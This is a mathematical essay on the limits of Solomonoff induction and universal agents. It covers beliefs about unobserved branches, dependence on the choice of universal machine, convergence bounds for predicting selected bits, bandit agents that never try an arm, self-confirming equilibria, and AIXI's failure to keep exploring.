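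One way to supply the missing answer is to let the process make rare errors and then shrink the error rate $\varepsilon$ to zero. The answer depends on the kind of error, even when the processes approach the same endless run of ones. If each symbol flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a 1 follows the break with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which tends to 1. If the process instead has a probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of changing permanently to zeros, a 1 follows the break with probability 0, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

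Another option is to define the truth as one particular program's rule for continuing any history. The question then has a correct answer, but two rules that differ only after a zero generate the same stream, so observing it never changes the odds between them.

If a physical device produces the ones, someone could force a zero into its memory and watch what it prints next. People usually seem to have this outcome in mind when they ask what would have happened. It is a fact about the device, but $\mu$ does not contain it, and the convergence theorems compare $M$ only with $\mu$. Hutter and Muchnik make the related point in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) that convergence with probability one implies nothing about any particular sequence of measure zero. If $\mu$ produces only ones, every sequence containing a zero has measure zero.

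### How the choice of machine sets the odds

The constants in the derivation depend on the universal machine, and a suitable machine can make the odds after the break arbitrarily high or low.

Any universal machine $U$ can be used to build a machine $U'$ that first reads $k$ bits of its input. If all of them are zeros, $U'$ runs $U$ on the rest of the input. Otherwise it decodes a number $n$ from the rest of the input, prints $n$ ones and a zero, and then prints ones forever. $U'$ is universal because any program for $U$ works on $U'$ with $k$ zeros in front of it.

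Let $M'$ be the universal distribution for $U'$. The special instructions contribute at least $(1-2^{-k})\,2^{-K(n)}$ to $M'(1^n0)$, and in all of that contribution the next symbol is a 1. The programs for $U$ contribute at most $2^{-k}\,C\,2^{-K(n)}$. So, for every $n$,

$$M'(0\mid 1^n0)\le\frac{C\,2^{-k}}{1-2^{-k}}.$$

With $C=1000$ and $k=30$, the probability of a 0 is below one in a million after every possible break. A machine that prints zeros instead of ones after the break produces an equally strong and permanent belief in the opposite.

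The difference between the two machines hardly matters on observed streams. $M'$ is at least $2^{-30}M$ everywhere, so the upper bound on its total squared error exceeds the bound for $M$ by at most $30\ln 2$, or about 21. Both inductors' predictions converge to the true probabilities on the stream of any computable process.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes the standard reply to the complaint that Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, which is that priors based on different machines converge as the data increase. This reply works well for the observed stream, but it has exceptions. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) proves that for every universal machine there are a second machine and a stream on which the predictions of the two do not converge. The reply does not apply to an unobserved branch, because no data arrive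 from it.

Sterkenburg also explains that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant, which becomes negligible relative to those lengths. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. A question about what follows a particular unobserved history falls under the second case.

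A privileged machine would remove the problem. Hutter calls the search for "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Sterkenburg describes Müller's 2010 attempt to rank universal machines by how often each would appear in the long run if they emulated one another at random. That long-run distribution does not exist, and Müller concluded that no similar approach could completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious flaw but eventually accepted the choice of machine as a way to put prior information into the predictor. Other researchers have used the same freedom to build priors that mislead agents.

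### Simple laws and their exceptions

These constructions may seem to prove too much, because people hold well-founded beliefs about things that nobody has observed. They do so because simple laws apply to observed and unobserved cases alike, and a Solomonoff inductor can reason the same way. The rule for switch is the rule for copy plus an exception, and if the exception takes $k$ extra bits to write down, copy starts with $2^k$ times the weight of switch.

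Take $k=10$, and add the hypothesis "noise", under which every bit is a coin flip, with the same prior weight as copy. The opening bit is 1, and we want the probability that the second bit of a pair would have matched the first if the opening bit had been 0. Before any pairs arrive, this probability is 75%, since copy guarantees a match and noise makes it an even chance. Each matching pair then halves the weight of noise relative to copy. After twenty pairs noise has almost no weight left, and the probability of a match on the other branch is 1024/1025, or 99.9%. The inductor has become confident about a branch it never observed, and its belief is correct if copy is true.

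The remaining doubt, 1/1025, never shrinks. If switch is true, the predictor gives the truth a probability of only 1/1025. In that case, the data have lowered the probability it gives the true outcome on the unobserved branch from 25% to 0.1%. A single pair from that branch would refute copy, but the stream will never contain one.

The doubt grows with the number of rivals. If a hundred different ten-bit exceptions all predict a mismatch on the branch, their combined probability is 100/1124, or about 9%.

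Permanent doubt may be justified. If worlds occurred with frequencies equal to the prior weights, the exception would hold in one out of every 1,025 worlds that fit the data, and a predictor whose doubt fell below 1/1025 would be overconfident. Under this assumption, the predictor treats the branch correctly, and only the ten-bit figure is open to question.

The exception in this example depends on a condition that a few bits can describe. An exception for one particular pair, such as "copy, except in pair $n$ if its first bit is 0", has to specify $n$, so its weight relative to copy is about $2^{-K(n)}$. The doubt about any given fork still stays fixed once the stream has passed it, but later forks typically start with less doubt. The transfer of evidence also depends on keeping copy and noise as separate hypotheses. If we average them into a single hypothesis, the mixture assigns the same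 probabilities to all strings as before, but the belief about the other branch stays near 75% forever, because the data can no longer move weight from one part to the other. Sterkenburg shows that a universal distribution likewise equals many different mixtures, so $M$ alone does not determine the result of this method of averaging.

The argument from simple laws is also weak after $1^n0$. The zero contradicts the simple law "only ones", which leaves a choice among exceptions whose description lengths differ by a limited number of bits.

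### Grue

Whether an exception adds ten bits to a hypothesis depends on the language in which the hypothesis is written. Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue" illustrates this. In Hutter's version, one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and the other is that emeralds are green until 2020 and blue afterward. The first is shorter in a language whose basic color terms are "green" and "blue". But if the basic terms are instead "grue", meaning green until 2020 and blue afterward, and "bleen", meaning blue until 2020 and green afterward, then the second hypothesis is just "all emeralds are grue", and the first needs a date. A universal machine with "grue" among its basic instructions would therefore give the second hypothesis more weight, and odds of 1024 to 1 in favor of the first could become 1024 to 1 in favor of the second.

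Observation can settle the dated version of the riddle, unlike questions about unobserved branches. The year 2020 came and emeralds stayed green, which refuted the second hypothesis in either language. Replacing the date with a condition on observation makes the riddle permanent: every emerald that somebody examines at some time is green, and all the others are blue. No examination can count against this hypothesis. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory, and here all the evidence that anyone could ever collect would fit both hypotheses.

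*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* defends the preference for simplicity as common sense. Someone who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects the next to be 4, although a numbering by primes would make it 5, and a person who gave serious weight to every such alternative could not function. This is a fair description of how people reason, and the habit has a good record, but only in cases where the walker reached the next house. Inferring that it also works for houses nobody reaches is another extrapolation from observed to unobserved cases, and someone who doubts the first has no reason to accept the second.

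A more modest defense succeeds. Suppose that translating between two languages takes at most $c$ bits in either direction. An exception that adds $k$ bits to a law in one language then adds at least $k-2c$ in the other, since translation can shorten the law with the exception by at most $c$ and lengthen the law alone by at most $c$. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable. With $c=100$, an exception that adds 500 bits on one machine adds at least 300 on the other, so it has negligible weight in both inductors. Elaborate conspiracies about an unobserved branch are therefore negligible on every machine in a broad family. A ten-bit exception is not negligible on all of them, because translation could make the law with the exception simpler than the law alone.

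*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the convergence theorems do not justify the preference for simplicity. The predictors with this preference are exactly the mixtures over all effective hypotheses, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the theorems prove that these predictors converge on the truth if it is among those hypotheses. The proof requires the true hypothesis to have a positive weight, but that weight need not reflect its simplicity. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's method rests on the assumption that the source of the data is effective, and that simplicity plays no separate part in its success.

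Hutter has a partial answer for the observed stream. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ give an error bound that no other simply computable choice of weights can improve by more than an additive constant. A constant of ten bits adds only about 7 to a bound on the total error over an infinite stream, but it is as large as the entire difference between the copy and switch hypotheses.

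## Proofs and a counterexample on predicting selected bits

Hutter asked whether a Solomonoff inductor would learn to predict the second bit of each pair if that bit always copies the first but the first bits are incomputable. The answer bears on how general sequence prediction is. Sterkenburg suggests that sequence prediction may be universal to the extent that we can translate other learning problems into it, and learning from labeled examples is an obvious test of whether we can.

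### Why Solomonoff's bound does not apply

Solomonoff's bound needs a computable $\mu$. Without one, the hypothesis "copy" still limits $M$'s errors, but only loosely. $M$'s loss on each symbol is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability $M$ gave that symbol. Copy gives a history of $n$ pairs probability $2^{-n}$, so by dominance $M$'s total loss on that history is at most $n$ bits plus a constant.

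This limit covers the first and second bits together. If the first bits really are coin flips, $M$ loses about $n$ bits on them, which leaves almost nothing for errors on the second bits. But if the first bits have some structure and $M$ loses only 0.9 bits on each, then after a million pairs the limit allows a loss of 100,000 bits on the second bits, and this amount keeps growing with the number of pairs.

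The allowance can be much larger. Let the $i$th first bit record whether the $i$th program halts. No program can compute this sequence, but a program given $n$ and the number of the first $n$ programs that halt can run them all until that many have halted, then print the first $n$ bits. For $n=1000$, the two numbers take roughly 30 bits to specify. Ignoring constants, $M$ therefore gives the history of 1,000 pairs a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, while copy guarantees only $2^{-1000}$.

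Bayesian mixing alone does not solve the problem either. Take an equal mixture of copy and a hypothesis "zeros first", under which the first bit of every pair is 0 and the second is a coin flip. Suppose the stream is all zeros. Each hypothesis predicts one bit of every pair perfectly and treats the other as a coin flip, so their weights are equal again after each complete pair. After the first bit of the next pair, zeros first has weight 2/3 and copy has weight 1/3, so the mixture gives the correct second bit a probability of $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$. This probability stays at 2/3 for every pair, even though the second bit always equals the first.

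$M$ succeeds on this particular stream because it includes the program that prints only zeros. No program prints an incomputable stream, so a proof that $M$ succeeds on one has to use some property that ordinary mixtures lack.

### The theorem for normalized M

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane describe the predictable part of the stream with a function $f$. For every finite string, $f$ returns 0 or 1 or abstains, and a program must be able to compute which. A position is selected if $f$ returns a bit when given the bits that actually preceded it. For the copying pattern, $f$ returns the last bit of any string of odd length and abstains on strings of even length.

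Let $\omega$ be any infinite sequence on which $f$ is never wrong. The theorem is that if $f$ selects infinitely many positions in $\omega$, the probability that normalized $M$ gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1.

For the proof, let $x$ be the history before a selected position, $b$ the correct next bit and $\bar b$ the wrong one. The string $x\bar b$ contradicts $f$ at its last bit and nowhere earlier. No string of this kind is the beginning of another, so the values of $M$ on all such strings sum to at most one. A program can also recognize these strings, because it can compute $f$ everywhere. The argument that bounded the probability of a break in a run of ones therefore applies here too:

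$$M(x\bar b)\le C\,2^{-K(x\bar b)}.$$

Changing the last bit of a string takes only a fixed instruction, so $K(x\bar b)$ and $K(xb)$ differ by at most a constant. This gives

$$1-M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)\;\le\;\frac{M(x\bar b)}{M(xb)}\;\le\;C'\,\frac{2^{-K(xb)}}{M(xb)}.$$

Up to constant factors, $2^{-K(xb)}$ is the probability that a machine fed random bits prints exactly $xb$ and halts, while $M(xb)$ is the probability that it prints $xb$ and perhaps more. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the ratio $2^{-K(xb)}/M(xb)$ tends to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the proof. The argument uses no distribution for the bits outside the pattern, so they can be arbitrary.

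The four mathematicians did not publish their result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the proof, although Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, thank Miller for a copy of the note. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's error bounds imply the same convergence, so the theorem no longer depends on the unpublished proof.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the unselected bits. An adversary who knows the values of $M$ can always choose, as the first bit of a pair, whichever bit is less likely under normalized $M$. $M$ then gives the actual first bit a probability of at most 1/2 in every pair, although its probability for the second bit still tends to 1.

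The theorem also does not guarantee good predictions by any particular time. Suppose the first $n$ pairs are all 11 and the next pair begins with 0, so copying requires another 0. $M$'s probability for a 1 after a run of ones and a single zero stays above a positive constant, however long the run. A million pairs of 11 therefore do not make $M$ confident that a 0 will follow a 0. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns one infinite sequence at a time, and each sequence has only one first zero.

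Lattimore and colleagues extend the result to functions $f$ that a program can compute on every beginning of the actual sequence but perhaps not on other strings. They suspect that the result fails if $f$ may abstain by running forever. Such an $f$ could predict a 1 whenever a certain program halts and otherwise never answer. The first step of the proof doesn't work for functions of this kind, because no program can reliably find the first place where a string contradicts $f$.

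The rule must also hold without exception. If the second bit copies the first only 90% of the time, neither this theorem nor the later error bounds apply.

### How unnormalized M fails

Without normalization, programs that print $x$ and then nothing more lower the probabilities of both possible next bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which these programs keep a substantial share of the weight.

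They first build a string $z$ for a given number $n$. They start with the empty string and compute increasing approximations to $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$. As soon as one approximation exceeds $2^{-n}$, they append the other bit to $z$ and repeat the process. Each addition leaves behind a branch with probability above $2^{-n}$. These branches do not overlap, so there are fewer than $2^n$ additions, and $z$ eventually stops growing. At that point, $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ are both at most $2^{-n}$.

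$M(z)$ itself is much larger. A program that knows $n$ can carry out the same procedure and print each bit as it adds it, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. After the last addition, the program goes on watching the approximations forever without printing anything. Dividing gives

$$M(0\mid z)+M(1\mid z)\le C\,2^{\,1-n+K(n)}.$$

With $n=100$ and $K(n)$ around 12, the two probabilities sum to about $2^{-87}$, ignoring the constant, so nearly all the weight is on programs that have stopped printing.

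Joining such strings together for suitable, increasing values of $n$ gives an infinite sequence on which the sum repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The final step is to write every bit twice. A program that stops after some bit of the original sequence becomes a program that stops halfway through the corresponding pair. The lost probability therefore carries over, up to a constant factor, to the predictions of the second bit in each pair. For infinitely many pairs, $M$ gives the second bit a probability at least a fixed amount below 1.

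On this sequence, the probability $M$ gives to the wrong bit tends to zero, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above a positive constant. Guessing the more probable bit therefore works equally well with normalized or unnormalized $M$. The missing probability belongs to programs that will never print another bit, and normalization removes the error by conditioning on there being another bit.

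Lost probability is harmless on a computable stream. The amounts lost at successive steps belong to different programs, so they sum to at most one. $M(x)$ stays above a positive constant there, so the losses relative to $M(x)$ also have a finite sum and therefore tend to zero. On an incomputable stream, $M(x)$ itself tends to zero, so a tiny loss can be a large fraction of what remains.

Solomonoff preferred the normalized form for another reason, its smaller error bound on computable sources. Its predictions are also no harder to approximate. The failure may depend on the choice of $M$, which Lattimore and colleagues define through a universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the same failure occurs for some other maximal semimeasures but not all.

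### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 paper proves no rate of convergence. It asks whether the total error at the selected positions is at most a constant times $K(f)$, by analogy with the bound for computable sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since shown that no such bound holds, although the sum of the squared errors is finite.

Their proof of the upper bound again uses the wrong turns, the strings that first contradict the rule at their last bit. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that $M$ gives to the wrong turn after $x$. The sum of all the $w(x)$ is at most one. The aim is to construct a semimeasure $B$ that has enough probability wherever many wrong turns lie along one path. Since $M$ dominates $B$, $M$ also has enough probability there, so the probability of each wrong turn is small by comparison.

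Choose a number $C$ and start with $B=0$. Whenever some path contains $C$ places at which $w(x)$ exceeds $B(x)/C$, add a small probability $\delta$ to $B$ along the whole path. This lowers the excess $w(x)-B(x)/C$ by $\delta/C$ at each of the $C$ places, so by $\delta$ in total. The excesses sum to at most $\sum_x w(x)$, so the additions to $B$ sum to at most one and $B$ is a semimeasure. In the end, every path contains fewer than $C$ places at which $w(x)/B(x)$ exceeds $1/C$.

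If this held for all values of $C$ at once, the $n$th largest ratio on any path would be at most $1/n$. The squares $1/n^2$ have a finite sum, about 1.64, although the sum of $1/n$ diverges. Handling all values of $C$ with one $B$ gives a slightly weaker bound, but the squares still have a finite sum. For a rule that a $k$-bit program can check, the summed squared error of normalized $M$ is at most a constant times $k^4 4^k$.

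This bound is weak. For $k=20$ it is about $2\times10^{17}$ times an unknown constant, whereas the bound for a computable sequence with a 20-bit description is about 14 plus a constant. The bounds differ because their proofs use dominance differently. For a computable sequence, the factor $2^{-k}$ appears inside a logarithm and adds $k\ln 2$ to the bound. In this proof, $B$ depends on the rule, so the factor multiplies every error. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in $k$ is possible for all rules.

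The bound holds for every sequence that obeys the rule; the 2011 theorem gives no such bound. For any $\varepsilon$, it limits the number of selected positions at which the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, whatever the values of the arbitrary bits. The first zero after a long run of 11s can still come arbitrarily late, but a sequence can contain only a limited number of such surprises.

Without the squares, the sum of the errors is unbounded. Andreev and Kumok had constructed a sequence along which the ratios $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ have an infinite sum. Since the 2011 proof bounds each error by one of these ratios, it could not have shown that the sum of the errors is finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt the construction to the errors themselves and find strings of growing length $N$ on which the summed error is at least a constant times $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. This lower bound holds even for the rule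 that every second bit is 0.

The growth is extremely slow. Without the constant, the expression is 1.8 for $N=2^{64}$ and about 10 for $N=2^{1024}$. The divergence rules out the bound Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, but it would be undetectable in any stream a person could observe.

Classifiers allow a much better bound. Suppose a learner starts with all classifiers that have programs of up to $k$ bits and answer within some fixed time limit, and always follows the majority of those that have made no mistake so far. Each wrong answer eliminates at least half of the remaining classifiers, so about $k$ mistakes leave only one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the same idea to build a single $B$ that works for all these classifiers at once. Describing this $B$ requires little more than the number $k$, so the factor $2^k$ disappears. The summed squared error is then at most a constant times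 $k^3(\log k)^4$. For $k=20$, this is about 3 million times the constant.

### Treating the arbitrary bits as inputs

All these bounds are for a predictor that has to predict the arbitrary bits too. Solomonoff's operator induction takes them as inputs instead. Let the questions $Q_i$ be descriptions of mushrooms, let the answers $A_i$ tell whether they are edible, and let each function $O_j$ give probabilities for answers. After $n$ questions with answers, the predicted probability of the next answer $A_{n+1}$ is proportional to

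$$\sum_j a_j\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}O_j(A_i\mid Q_i),$$

where the prior weight $a_j$ is about $2^{-\ell}$ for a function with a description of $\ell$ bits. If a probabilistic rule of $k$ bits generates the answers, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, is less than $k\ln 2$. The rule may be noisy, and the questions need no distribution.

Operator induction assumes that each answer depends only on its own question. In *On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (2008), Chernov, Shen and colleagues developed a version in which each answer can depend on everything before it. They wanted to describe processes in which only some parts have probabilities. For example, lottery numbers have a probability distribution, but nobody has one for the text of newspapers. We would still suspect fraud if a rule predicted the lottery numbers from the previous day's newspaper,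 but not if it recovered them from the next day's, which may have printed the results.

The online semimeasure of Chernov and colleagues assigns a number to each history $X_1,b_1,X_2,b_2,\dots$ of inputs $X_i$ and output bits $b_i$. The number stays the same when an input arrives, and the numbers for the two possible next output bits sum to at most the number before them. They prove that among the lower semicomputable online semimeasures there is a largest one, up to a constant factor. It corresponds to a universal machine that receives each input only after it has printed all the earlier outputs.

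Solomonoff's original argument works again in this setting. Inputs do not change the number, so its value for a history is the product of the probabilities it gave to the output bits alone. If a $k$-bit classifier determines the outputs, dominance keeps this product above a constant times $2^{-k}$ for any inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov take logarithms to obtain a total error of at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant. The bound does not require squaring the errors or normalization, and it holds even on the inputs for which the total error of normalized $M$ grows without bound.

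For learning from labeled examples, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Predictor | Assumption about items and labels | Limit on the total error in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ on the whole stream (Solomonoff) | A computable $\mu$ generates both | Expected squared error: about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $\mu$ must describe the items too |
| Normalized $M$ on the whole stream (Bauwens and Kuznetsov) | Any items; a $k$-bit classifier with a fixed time limit | Squared error: a constant times $k^3(\log k)^4$; no limit on the plain sum |
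| Operator induction (Solomonoff) | Any items; a $k$-bit rule gives label probabilities | Expected squared error: $k\ln 2$ |
| Largest online semimeasure (Bauwens and Kuznetsov) | Any items; a $k$-bit classifier | Plain sum: $k\ln 2$ plus a constant |

If we know in advance which parts of the stream are items and which are labels, the inputs approach is clearly better for predicting labels. But $M$ doesn't need to be given this division, and can discover a rule for the second bits, or for every seventh bit.

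The forum post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* proposes a design between the two. The predictor receives the whole stream, but a hypothesis may predict only some of the bits. At the other positions, the predictor treats the hypothesis as if it agreed with the mixture, so its weight does not change. The draft postpones its proof, but a short calculation bounds the error when the selected bits follow an exact rule. At each selected bit, the weight of the correct hypothesis grows by a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the mixture's probability for that bit. A weight cannot exceed 1, so if it starts at $2^{-k}$, the product of all the $p$'s must be at least $2^{-k}$, which again limits the total error to $k\ln 2$. The calculation assumes that the predictor can determine when a hypothesis is abstaining, but no program can determine this for every other program. The draft avoids this problem by limiting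 the hypotheses' computing time.

### When separate predictors do worse

We could also use two online predictors, one for the first bits with the second bits as inputs and another for the second bits with the first as inputs. This changes nothing for a computable distribution. Bauwens (2013) proves in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* that every computable semimeasure is the product of a part for the odd positions and a part for the even ones. $M$ cannot be factored this way into lower semicomputable parts, and on some sequences it predicts much better than the two online predictors together.

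The even complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces each even bit when given all the bits before it. The odd complexity is defined the same way for the odd bits. Bauwens likens this to two actors who each learn only their own half of a dialogue. For some strings, each half takes almost as much effort as the whole, so the actors' combined effort is nearly twice that of one person learning the whole play, rather than equal to it as one would expect.

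Bauwens also constructs a sequence on which the two complexities together exceed the complexity of the whole by about 0.2 bits per symbol. Over a million bits, the pair of online predictors loses at least about 200,000 bits more than $M$ does. The second bit of each pair, together with the earlier history, determines the first bit, so the rule works backward in time, as with the next day's newspaper. If we swap the two bits in every pair, a program of constant length can predict one of the halves perfectly, and the excess disappears.

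No program can approximate $M$'s predictions from below, so its predictions for the odd bits do not form a lower semicomputable online semimeasure. This is why $M$ can outperform the best online predictors.

The advantage depends on unlimited memory. In *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, Bauwens and Marchenko (2025) prove that when programs have limited memory, the odd and even complexities sum to at most the complexity of the whole string, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with the memory limit and the string's length. The two separate programs need about six more bits of memory per symbol of the string than the joint program.

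Bauwens and Marchenko explain, however, that a similar theorem for time-bounded programs would contradict the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. In Bauwens's example, it is easy to produce two large primes and multiply them, but very hard to find the primes from their product. How well a predictor with limited time performs can therefore depend heavily on which part of the data it receives as input and which part it has to predict.

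### Items that never arrive

The classification bounds cover only the labels of items that arrive. If every mushroom in the data is brown and edible, the rules "all mushrooms are edible" and "brown mushrooms are edible and red ones are poisonous" keep their prior odds, as copy and switch did. This holds for operator induction and for a mixture of the two rules, treated as online semimeasures.

If red mushrooms did arrive, the bound would limit the total error on them, because the first poisonous one would refute the simpler rule. But the error on that first red mushroom could be almost the maximum possible. AIXI's mixture also treats the agent's actions as inputs, and in that setting the agent decides whether a red mushroom ever arrives.

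## Theorems on agents that never try an action

An agent that wrongly believes an action is bad may never take it, and so never correct the belief. The agent can then lose reward at every step, whereas a wrong belief about an unobserved branch does not by itself increase a pure predictor's error.

### An arm that the agent never pulls

Suppose an agent faces a two-armed bandit problem, in which it must pull one of two arms at every step. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm either always pays 0 or always pays 1, so a single pull would reveal which. The agent's prior odds are 8 to 1 that it pays 0.

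The agent discounts the future, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as a reward now, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Pulling the safe arm forever is then worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent pulls the risky arm once, there is a 1/9 chance that it finds a 1 and collects 1 at every step from then on. There is an 8/9 chance that it gets nothing this time and goes back to the safe arm. Altogether, the test is worth

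$$\frac19\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac89\cdot\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1+4\gamma}{9(1-\gamma)},$$

which exceeds $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ only if $\gamma$ is greater than 7/8.

With $\gamma=0.8$, the safe arm is worth 2.5 and the test about 2.33, so the agent pulls the safe arm. This gives it no information about the risky arm, so it faces the same comparison at every later step. It always assigns probability 1/9 to the hypothesis that the risky arm yields rewards. If that hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.5 at every step.

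If the prior odds are $k$ to 1 against the arm, the agent tries it only when $\gamma>1-1/k$. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent plans for, it must plan for more than $k$ steps. Under Solomonoff's weights, this means more than 1,024 steps if the favorable environment takes ten more bits to describe, and about a trillion if it takes forty more.

Testing does not always help, because real tests are usually noisy. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this is often the same problem as a two-armed bandit, and that the seller's best policy is to experiment. But Rothschild showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may not learn the true demand.

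A noisy version of the risky arm shows why. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, which the agent at first considers equally likely, and let $\gamma$ be 0.8. The agent begins with the risky arm because its expected reward equals the safe arm's and pulling it also provides information. Four failures in a row would lower the agent's probability that the arm is the good one to 16/97, or 16.5%. Another pull would then lose more expected reward than it could gain, even if it revealed for certain whether the arm is good, so the agent switches permanently to the safe arm if it has not already done so. A good arm's first four pulls would all fail in 2.6% of cases, so at least 2.6% of agents with a good risky arm permanently abandon it for the worse safe arm.

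### Learning the value of one's own policy

There is a convergence theorem for agents, and it covers exactly the part of the problem that the two-arm agent gets right. Let $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ be the discounted reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\nu$ after the history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the true environment $\mu$ has a positive weight in the mixture $\xi$, then for any policy $\pi$

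$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to 0$$

with probability one as the history grows, provided that the agent follows $\pi$. The name for this is on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved it for Bayesian mixtures in a weaker form, in which the average error over possible histories tends to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains the stronger version.

The proof reduces the problem to sequence prediction. A policy and an environment together generate a single stream of actions, observations and rewards. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to this stream, so the agent's beliefs about its future merge with the truth. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values differ by no more than the probabilities do. Leike derives the same convergence for agents that use only the hypothesis with the shortest total description, so the theorem and its limitations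 are not specific to Bayesian averaging.

In the theorem, the policy $\pi$ both generates the history and is the policy whose value the agent estimates. If the agent follows $\pi$, the theorem gives no guarantee about its estimate of any other policy's value. In the two-arm example, the agent's estimate for "always safe" is 0.5, which is correct from the beginning. Its estimate for "always risky" is 1/9, while the true value is either 0 or 1. *Exploration Potential* (2016) warns that on-policy value convergence does not mean that the agent's model of its environment approaches the truth.

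### Players who never test their beliefs

Economists found a similar gap in game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat a game endlessly and update their beliefs about one another's strategies by Bayes' rule. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately. Kalai and Lehrer conclude from this that players who know their own payoffs and maximize them end up playing according to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others.

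Learning only ensures that the moves the players make look like those of a Nash equilibrium. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can remain wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but need not be correct about what would happen off it.

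Suppose a firm can enter a market. Entering would gain it 1 if the established company shared the market and lose it 1 if the company started a price war. The firm expects a price war, so it stays out every year, though the company would in fact have shared the market. Neither ever sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. An observer who saw only their moves could not distinguish this from a Nash equilibrium in which the company really would start a price war.

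Levine and Fudenberg also claimed that, under certain conditions, a self-confirming equilibrium has the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved this theorem with a counterexample. So when beliefs off the path are wrong, even the observed moves may differ from those of any Nash equilibrium.

Knowledge from another source can correct such beliefs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine study players who use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about moves off the path. If the firm knows that a price war would cost the company more than sharing, it can infer that the company would share. This works well when the other side is a rational player with known interests, but it doesn't apply to a slot machine, which has no interests.

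Kalai and Lehrer's later paper, *Subjective games and equilibria* (1995), applies a related concept to bandits, including single-player ones. Players who maximize expected payoff under their own beliefs converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which their observations give them no reason to change their beliefs or behavior. The two-arm agent with $\gamma=0.8$ is in such an equilibrium from its first step.

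### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI has a much richer prior than the two-arm agent. Researchers conjectured that it would be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment the value of its policy would approach the best value still attainable. Orseau disproved this in 2010, and *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) is the journal version. The proof, as Leike presents it, surprisingly uses on-policy value convergence.

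Let $\mu$ be an environment with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.5. "Explore" leads into a corridor that gives a reward of 0 at every step and eventually returns the agent to the start. An agent that enters the corridor at step $t$ stays inside until only a fraction $1/t$ of its discounted future remains, so the corridor is longer the later the agent enters.

Suppose that AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. Each time it entered the corridor, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, so by on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of that value would tend to zero at those times. But $\mu$ is deterministic and consistent with every observation, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w_\mu$. Staying is worth 0.5 in $\mu$, so AIXI can always expect at least $0.5\,w_\mu$ by staying. AIXI would not choose a policy that it expects to be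 worth less, which contradicts the assumption. There is therefore some step $t_0$ after which it never explores.

Another environment can be identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$ but give a reward of 1 for exploring at every step from then on. AIXI has the same experiences there as in $\mu$ and makes the same choices. It receives 0.5 per step forever, while the best policy receives 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI stops exploring because it estimates its own prospects accurately and learns how little reward exploration has brought. The proof works for any positive $w_\mu$. Orseau's theorem covers every Bayesian agent whose mixture includes all computable environments, whatever weights it gives them, so it is stronger than the claim in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which attributes the failure to unfortunate choices of prior.

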